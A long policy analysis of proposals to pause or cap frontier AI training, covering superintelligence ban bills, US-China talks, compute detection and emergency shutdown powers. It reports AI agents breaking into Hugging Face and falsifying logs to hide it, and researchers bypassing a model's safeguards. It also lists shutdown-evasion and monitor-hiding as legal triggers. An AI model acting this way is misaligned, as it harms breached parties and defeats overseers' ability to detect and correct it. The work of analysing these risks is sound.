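In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 open letter, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement, whose signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. It describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It sets no threshold for training runs and doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition or decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

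Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill with similar aims on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before deploying them, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

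Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. Companies that broke the law could lose their authorisation to operate, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Casar told reporters on a call that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). The bill would prohibit that process, which a 90-day wait would only slow.

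Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but it is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It was still in committee in early November and, like the FRONTIER Act, will lapse in January. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by calling for the ban again.

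### Can anyone apply the definitions before training?

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, defined it as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that developers could easily modify to reach that level. Leading models already match people at a broad range of written tasks, so this version could have banned products already on sale. The release of 23 September, reprinted by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

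Neither summary specifies which humans are the standard. A model may be better than the average person at law, medicine and programming but worse than the best specialists in each. The number of domains is also unclear, since "programming" could count as one domain or many.

The developer of Model 4 has a more basic difficulty. It can calculate the training compute before the run, but it doesn't know in how many domains the finished model will surpass people, and post-training or new tools could later change that number.

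| Trigger | Can Model 4's developer apply it before training? |
|---|---|
| Compute cap | Yes, from the planned parameters and tokens |
| Waiting period | Yes, if it knows when it finished the earlier model and how it will use that model |
| Perplexity limit | Roughly, by extrapolating from smaller models |
| Capability threshold | Only by forecast, and then by testing partly trained versions |
| Ban on AI that exceeds humans in most domains | No, except when the answer is obvious |
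| Ban on AI that can disempower humanity | No, and testing it afterwards could be dangerous |

The bill partly avoids this problem by also banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Testers can look for these abilities in partly trained versions, before a model is superhuman at anything. Taken literally, though, the category would include many existing chatbots, which can write a convincing lie, and coding agents that can change how they work by editing their own software. The department would have to set a minimum level for each ability to keep the ban from covering much of the industry.

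The pause on advanced AI is the part of the bill that could most easily apply before training. Tom's Guide reports that the restrictions depend on "certain technical requirements". If these include a compute threshold, a developer can tell in advance whether it needs permission. The department could then review the plan, require tests during the training run and stop the run if dangerous abilities appeared. The ban on superintelligence would then mostly be grounds for refusing permission or ordering a company to destroy a finished model.

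Criminal penalties require more precision, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. The phrase "exceeds human cognitive performance" would be open to that challenge. Tom's Guide reports that the prison terms would apply to people who violate the law recklessly, which in American criminal law usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. A prosecutor would have to show that executives saw a substantial risk that the run would produce superintelligence and went ahead anyway. The best evidence would be the company's own forecasts. Executives might avoid writing any, so the department would need to require a capability forecast in every plan it reviewed.

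## The argument for pausing training, premise by premise

Proposals to halt, cap or slow the training of frontier models differ in their thresholds and triggers, but their supporters mostly rely on the same reasoning. It has five premises:

1. Continued frontier training carries a serious chance of catastrophe.
2. Safety work can't keep up at the current pace, but could with more time.
3. Stopping large training runs would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities.
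4. Rival companies and countries would keep to a pause, or someone could make them.
5. The expected gain exceeds the cost of delay.

### Premise 1: a serious chance of catastrophe

The most direct evidence comes from this year's incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody, but more capable agents behaving the same way could do far more damage. Amodei's warning about networks of hijacked computers is a forecast of such damage in the next six to 12 months.

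That would be a long time at the current rate of progress. Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI's cybersecurity capabilities double every five months. At that rate, they would grow between 2.3-fold and 5.3-fold over the period of Amodei's forecast.

Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, nevertheless doubt that the case for severe risk is strong enough yet. They accept that AI is taking over more and more AI research, but find it less clear how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. They propose that the government decide in advance what level of automated research is likely to pose severe risks, and only push companies to move resources away from the riskiest work once they exceed that level.

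In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025), the lead author of the MIRI draft agreement, gives the usual reply. He compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The driver doesn't know where the edge is, so he should brake now rather than wait to see it.

The comparison is persuasive against anyone who accepts there is a cliff and wants to stop just before it. It is less persuasive to someone who doubts the cliff exists, which is closer to Fist and Khan's position. But their plan works only if officials can tell when a company has reached the dangerous level, and tests often miss capabilities that a model has.

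### Premise 2: more time would make AI safer

Scher objects that the plan to race ahead of China leaves American companies only a couple of months to solve every safety problem they might face. Amodei, who also thinks that time matters, described current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, according to The Indian Express. If he is right, safety researchers could keep learning for a good while without new models, which weakens the objection that a pause would leave them with nothing useful to study.

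Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. In his November essay, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what happens inside it, which safeguards they add and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He writes of the risks that, with the right choices, "we can make them very small". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

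The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks this is far too optimistic. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI do what people intend. He has taken into account the companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research, but calls those plans nebulous.

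Part of the disagreement may be about the goal. Lifland wants high confidence about systems far more capable than people. Amodei's examples of good practice, such as testing, safeguards and looking inside the model, also apply to existing models, and even his critics concede that they help with those. Thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of why the same approach would work for superintelligence, or how Amodei would notice if it didn't.

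That last criticism is hard to answer. Anthropic's promise to stop is useful only if the company has a test that would show safe development had become impossible, and a company facing competition has strong reasons to interpret an ambiguous result favourably. But nobody can verify an estimate of "many years" either, because it depends on research that people haven't done yet.

The answer to this question also determines how much international cooperation a pause requires. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown of a few months might fit within that lead, but one of many years could not. Lifland therefore thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He reads Amodei's essay as implying that the United States could make the risks very small largely by slowing down on its own.

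### Premise 3: stopping large runs would slow dangerous capabilities

Compute is one of the main inputs to AI progress, so stopping the largest training runs should slow it, but how much is less clear. Lifland's group modelled Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training its next model by six weeks while other research continued. The median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that is slightly too low.

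The same model gives much larger effects for the waiting periods that Amodei proposes. A wait of 60 to 90 days after every improvement would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Even Anthropic's 14-day trial period, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain, but they suggest that delaying one company's training run achieves little while the rest of its research continues.

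When a pause ends, progress could also jump to roughly where it would have been anyway. While companies can't do large training runs, factories can keep making chips and researchers can keep improving methods in small experiments. Companies can then use all the new chips and methods at once. This accumulated potential is called an overhang.

The table gives a rough estimate of the jump in "effective" compute when a pause ends. It assumes that the largest affordable training run grows fivefold a year and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. Together, these multiply the effective compute of the best run by 15 each year.

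| Length of pause | Chips and methods both accumulate | Only methods accumulate | Neither accumulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.9-fold | 1.7-fold | None |
| 1 year | 15-fold | 3-fold | None |
| 2 years | 225-fold | 9-fold | None |

In the second column, the pause delays dangerous models only by its own length plus the time needed to train the first new model. It also removes the intermediate models, whose failures might have warned people. If safety researchers used the pause badly, it could therefore be worse than no pause.

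These figures are upper bounds. Researchers would find fewer improvements without large experiments, and companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them, although demand for running existing models would continue. Governments could also lift the limit gradually. If they allowed a threefold increase in effective compute every six months and required tests at each step, a 225-fold jump would take five steps.

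Scher proposes restricting research as well as training to prevent an overhang. He argues that if governments banned only one, progress would continue through the other, often in ways that are hard to predict. But he also considers the research ban one of the weakest parts of his plan, because it is very hard to verify and would become even harder to verify once AI systems were doing most of the research.

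Another answer is the "hardwired pause" that Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday propose in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones, in some cases with an approved model's parameters built into the circuits. Governments would phase out the older chips as the new ones became available, so companies would have no stockpile to use in a new race. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the pause might last about ten years.

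This addresses the chips but not the methods, so the jump would be the one in the third column of the table instead of the second. Over ten years, even that jump would be enormous unless progress in methods slowed sharply.

### Premise 4: rivals would keep to a pause

Competition gives companies an obvious reason not to pause alone. Commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals sometimes can. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference with Boeing's handling of the 737 Max. At Asilomar, scientists agreed on precautions for the new DNA technologies, which did a lot to keep research from getting ahead of safety. Boeing hid the limitations of the 737 Max while it was trying to catch up with Airbus, and people died.

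A national law would solve much of this problem, since every company in the country would have to stop at the same time. But no government can make companies in other countries stop, which is why most objections to a pause end up being about China.

### The China objection

Muhammad Amir, who researches international security at Deakin University, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that even a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI systems, with agreed triggers and verification, would fail. He addresses this proposal rather than a permanent freeze on all AI, which few people want. He says each government would have to give up an advantage immediately without being able to confirm that its rival had done the same. He points out that within a year of the United States restricting exports of advanced chips, China's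 SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei.

One reply is that the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind the best American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models and methods. On this view, a US slowdown would also slow Chinese companies to some extent.

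The estimate relies on work by the Institute for Progress, which found that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. On past trends, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies then recover about six and a half months by training on the outputs of American models. If each month of lead requires the same proportional advantage in compute, the lead from compute alone is:

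lead in months = 13 × log(R) ÷ log(16)

R is the ratio of American to Chinese compute. If the American laboratories gave up half their compute, R would fall from 16 to 8 and their lead would shrink from 13 months to about 10, a loss of far less than half.

This is a good argument for pacing but a weaker one for a complete halt. If American companies stopped training, Chinese companies could go on learning from existing American models until they caught up, perhaps in about seven months. After that they would have to make progress with much less compute, but they could still take the lead. American companies could slow the catching up by making their models harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects copiers to find ways around them.

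Lifland accepts that the American lead is too short and would start with a pause. The United States would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. The plan's weakness is that a lead of seven to nine months leaves very little time to negotiate and verify such a treaty.

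Scher answers Amir differently, arguing that superintelligence isn't much like a nuclear weapon. A country with nuclear weapons gains an advantage over its enemies, but one that builds a superintelligence it can't control would be destroyed along with everyone else. If both governments believed this, neither would want to win the race. Amir thinks rivals can agree on restraints that benefit each of them whatever the other does, such as human control over lethal decisions. For governments that shared Scher's view, not building uncontrollable AI would be another such restraint. But a government that expected to keep control would still want to build superintelligence first, so the argument depends on both sides accepting premise 1.

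### The talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but not about a pause. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to create a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

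Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xi called for joint efforts to keep AI under human control. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

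Chips remain the main source of friction. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Ng reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls were unresolved (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Bessent has said the United States will continue to restrict sales of advanced chips to China (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

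These restrictions also make it harder to propose a slowdown. In his September essay, Amodei proposed a plan that included both coordination with China and tighter export controls. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. A Chinese official might reasonably ask why China should accept a slowdown whose supporters openly want to keep it behind.

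Even the incident channel needs more work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic rule requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. If he is right, a treaty on training runs is a long way off. Trump and Xi may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

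### How small a training run inspectors could find

Trust matters less if each side can check on the other. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this checking into three tasks for inspectors: monitoring the chips they know about, making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that have been hidden.

They expect the first two to remain possible even if the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. But finding hidden chips gets much harder as the groups get smaller.

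The main clue is cooling equipment. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled machines as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test on satellite images, an automatic classifier found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts but none of the smaller ones.

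Koopmanschap and Barten express this limit as a number of chips, whereas most proposals ban training runs above a certain number of operations. Even a small group of chips can complete a large run if given enough time. The table assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Chips | Can outsiders find the site? | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
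|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Very unlikely | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Difficult | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly, unless the owner hides it | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Probably, though hiding it is possible | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

The MIRI draft would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a site with 1,000 chips could exceed that in a month, so satellite images alone couldn't enforce the ban. Other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey set the limit at 10^27 FLOP. A site with 10,000 chips would need eight years to reach that, so inspectors would have a much better chance of catching a violation. But 10^27 FLOP is about twice the compute of the largest publicly known run, so a ban at that level would leave a lot of room for more dangerous models.

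The problem is worse if a government hides its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that after further tracing, roughly a million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips might still have no known owner. They can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. These findings are somewhat more credible because they don't help the case for an international treaty, which the researchers' employer, the Existential Risk Observatory, supports. But the figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

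Eichengreen and colleagues are more confident, because they consider a larger violation. They accept that nobody may be able to detect a small model trained on a single computer. But training a model significantly beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the owner would have to convince everyone else that the chips were being used for something harmless.

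That is true today, but better training methods would steadily reduce the number of chips needed. If a dangerous run needs 200,000 chips now and the requirement falls threefold a year, 10,000 would be enough in about 2.7 years. The requirement would stay above 10,000 for a decade only if it fell by no more than about 1.35-fold a year. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that the length of their pause depends on gains in training efficiency. So a ten-year pause probably needs either a very large slowdown in research or far better detection.

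### Premise 5: the gain is worth the cost

The first four premises can be partly true, so the last one has to combine them. Let p be the chance of catastrophe without a pause, f the share of that risk that a successful pause would remove, and h the chance that the pause holds. A failed pause might also make things worse, for instance by letting a less careful rival take the lead. If it raises the risk by g, the overall reduction in risk is:

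h × p × f − (1 − h) × g

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a successful pause would remove a fifth of that risk, the pause has an even chance of succeeding, and a failed pause would add one percentage point of risk. On average, the pause would then reduce the risk by half a percentage point, so it would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be more than 200 times as bad as the delay. If a failed pause would add two percentage points, the average reduction would be zero and the pause wouldn't be worth any delay.

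These numbers are invented, but they show how people who agree about the danger can disagree about a pause. They also suggest that economic damage is not enough to justify one. In this example, the expected benefit of preventing a $500 billion cyberattack is only $2.5 billion, which is small compared with the size of the AI industry. The argument depends mainly on disasters that kill enormous numbers of people or permanently remove human control.

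Amodei's main example of the harm a delay would do is in medicine. He went into AI because he thought it would eventually be the best way to speed up the search for treatments. If a pause delays a cure by two years, most of the world still gets it, but it comes too late for people who die in those two years.

Supporters of a pause reply that much of the benefit would continue, because people could go on using existing models and companies would find new applications for them. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, the English version of the article by Eichengreen and colleagues, also suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers might still have training chips. These preserves would reduce the benefits lost to a pause but bring back some of the risk, because someone would have to decide which projects were safe enough.

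The second drawback is political. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, criticising Amodei's proposed legislation. He objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also argues that only large companies can afford the lawyers needed to comply, so the existing leaders would write the rules and keep everyone else out. Fist and colleagues have a similar concern and oppose any new regulator likely to concentrate power in a few companies.

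Le Pogam's objection applies more to some policies than others. Officials who approve models one at a time have many chances to favour or punish a company. A fixed compute cap leaves them much less discretion, since the same limit applies to everyone. But a cap would protect the current leaders, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could go on selling the best existing models while no newcomer would be allowed to train a better one. Governments could respond by regulating prices or requiring the companies to license their models to others, though that would give officials more power again.

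Doing nothing is politically risky too. Fist and colleagues worry that if AI causes serious disruption before governments have prepared, the public reaction could lead to badly designed measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

It isn't clear which of these objections matters most to Amodei. Thezvi would like him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant country and company. If he said yes, his main objection would be to premise 4, and better verification might change his mind. If he said no, he would be rejecting premise 5 even under ideal conditions, so no treaty would satisfy him.

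### Which premises each policy needs

A short pause, a permanent cap and pacing don't depend on the premises to the same extent.

| Premise | Short pause (about six months) | Permanent cap | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Serious chance of catastrophe | Needed | Needed, and the danger must last | Needed, but a smaller risk is enough |
| 2. More time would help | Needed, and a few months must be enough to matter | Not needed | Needed |
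| 3. Stopping large runs slows dangerous capabilities | Needed, without a jump afterwards that cancels the gain | Needed, even as methods improve | Needed only in part, because it can also limit how companies use AI in research |
| 4. Rivals would keep to it | Mainly within one country, if its lead is long enough | Needed worldwide and indefinitely | Mainly within one country at first |
| 5. Gain exceeds cost | Needed, at a fairly low cost | Needed, at a very high cost | Needed, at a cost that depends on the speed limit |

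If premise 2 is false and no amount of research could make superintelligence safe, a permanent cap is the only one of the three proposals that makes sense. It could prevent the catastrophe, while a six-month pause or a slowdown would only postpone it. If premise 2 is true, a permanent cap would stay in force after it was no longer needed, so most of the proposed caps include conditions for lifting them.

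If safety will take many years, as Lifland thinks, a six-month pause would do little by itself. It would be far too short for the research and could end in a jump in capabilities. It could still show China that the United States was willing to stop, but its value would then depend on the agreement that followed. Pacing fits Amodei's view better, since he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. That is still longer than the six to 12 months by which he thinks American companies lead, so the United States could slow down that much on its own only if Chinese companies, with less to copy, slowed down too.

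## Legal powers to stop training, compared with what pause proposals ask

A government would need legal authority to impose a pause, but no AI law in force clearly lets an official stop a training run because the resulting model might be dangerous. Some laws let officials restrict a model's release, and a few may also cover models used only by the developer's staff. The main US federal bill would let officials restrict training as well, but only for one developer and a few months at a time.

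### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's strongest power over general-purpose models is in Article 93. Where it considers this necessary and appropriate, the Commission can request that a provider:

- comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU;
- take measures to mitigate risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level;
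- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission can fine a provider that refuses a request to withdraw or recall a model, so the power is stronger than the word "request" suggests. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also affects customers who already have the model.

Before requesting a measure, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. For example, a provider might offer to postpone its next training run.

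Without such an offer, Article 93 probably doesn't cover a new training run, because the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model concerns its availability on the market. If the Commission took Model 3 off the European market, the developer could still sell it elsewhere and train a successor.

The power to require mitigation is broader, since providers must also address risks that come from developing a model. The Commission treats later training by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle, so it could arguably ask the developer of Model 3 to stop another round of reinforcement learning. But a new pre-training run creates a new model, and the Act excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission would also need to evaluate the model first, which is hard when training has barely begun.

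For internal use, the answer depends on whether that use counts as placing the model on the market, which is unresolved. The Commission doesn't appear to have used Article 93 against any model yet.

### State laws, South Korea and China

California's SB 53 gives no official the power to halt training, internal use or release. The attorney general can only seek penalties. The law can restrict training only indirectly, by requiring a large developer to follow its own published framework. If the framework promises to stop training when a model reaches a certain capability, continuing is a violation. But the penalty is at most $1 million, about the cost of renting the chips for Model 4 for two days. The company can also rewrite the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

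New York comes slightly closer, because from January 2027 a large developer must register before it can lawfully develop a frontier model there. But the state doesn't assess a developer's models before registering it. Illinois requires outside audits, but its law doesn't appear to let anyone stop a training run based on an audit's findings.

A court might do more under general law. In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, the judge could order the company to stop harmful conduct. Since the state complains about how OpenAI isolates and monitors its tests, such an order would probably address those practices and not whether OpenAI may train larger models.

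South Korea's science minister can issue suspension orders, but probably not against a model still in training, because the safety duties bind companies that provide AI to others. Chinese regulators can withhold clearance for a public launch. The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law under which officials could stop any of the three activities.

### How the United States suspended two models in June

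In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to take two of the world's most capable models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of service. Anthropic had released them on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

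Three days later, the department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied, citing its own tests, that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the bypass as far more serious and said Anthropic had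 refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce had often used these letters to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Commerce based the letter on a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as China and Russia, and on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter covered all foreign nationals and didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models enabled.

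It is doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But a user who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model's parameters.

Commerce could argue that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unpersuasive because the same rules don't treat sharing the machine-readable form of a program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

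Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and found its legal basis plausible on its face, though he wrote before the letter became public. He noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. Legislators would have had little need for that bill if existing law clearly covered remote access.

A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, but the dispute ended before the courts settled the question. On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, Alper, Pitas and colleagues reported for Reuters. Fable returned the next day after about 19 days offline.

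In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the restrictions, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also rejects harmless requests more often.

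The letter shows how quickly a government can stop a release, but it would be a poor tool for stopping training, because an American company that trains a model at home with American staff exports nothing. A similar letter about an unreleased model could deny foreign researchers access to its parameters. That would slow many laboratories considerably, but the researchers' American colleagues could continue the work.

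Anthropic also had no published standard to meet under export law. The company supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to define the process. It argued that if officials treated every narrow bypass this way, no frontier developer could release a new model.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would replace this improvised power with a defined one. Under Section 8 of the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This is the only measure among the current laws and main bills that names all three activities. The procedure would work as follows:

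1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
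3. The provisional order expires after 45 days, or seven days after the decision on the hearing if that comes sooner.
4. To continue the halt, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one expires, with a written finding and the facts behind it. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, each time with a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

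The longest halt without a renewal is therefore 135 days. A six-month pause would need one renewal, and a ten-year pause would need about 40. The Secretary would have to lift the order earlier if the developer removed the danger.

The bill's threshold is lower than the word "imminent" suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of mass harm. Read literally, this would require the Secretary to show only that such a chance exists now, even if the harm might be years away. A court would probably expect more urgency, because otherwise the word "imminent" would add almost nothing.

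The bill is also unclear about when in a training run the power begins. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which Model 4 passes only late in its run. Model 4's developer could argue that until then no frontier model exists to suspend. The Secretary could reply that a company becomes a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of such a model, and that a power over development would be nearly useless if it began so late. The Secretary's reading is better, but clearer wording would avoid the dispute.

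Under Section 8, an order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. If the developer of Model 4 responded to an order by distilling the model into one the size of Model 1, the order would cover the smaller model too. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly work with them. An unrelated company that had already collected Model 4's answers could still train a model on them.

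An order can also be narrow. For example, the Secretary could ban the use of Model 4 in building its successor without restricting other internal uses. Anyone who disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, about 20 times the daily cost of renting Model 4's chips. Wilful violations could also lead to up to 10 years in prison.

Two limits make Section 8 unsuitable for a general moratorium. Each order must identify a developer and a model and describe the conduct that creates the risk, so the Secretary couldn't halt all large training runs on the ground that nobody knows which will be dangerous. Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage another letter like the one in June, though a government could try to avoid the rule by citing a different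 danger, such as foreign espionage.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Homeland Security Secretary a similar emergency power, but over systems already in use. Companies would have to be able to stop a system from running, cut off users and shut it down. After a serious incident, the Secretary could order them to do so.

The incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". It could be:

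- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- hiding a capability or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, which includes pursuing a goal the developer or operator didn't intend.

These triggers are easier to prove than an imminent catastrophe because an incident has already happened, but that also means the power comes too late to prevent the first one. The order has no fixed duration. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but must comply in the meantime or pay up to $20 million a day.

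The bill's list of possible measures isn't exhaustive, so the Secretary might try to stop a training run. A court would probably be sceptical, since every measure required of companies concerns a system already running.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The Secretary could have countered that the other model involved was already on the market, and that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", which the agents had left. But OpenAI could have relied on the exception for "other structured testing", which does not require a controlled environment.

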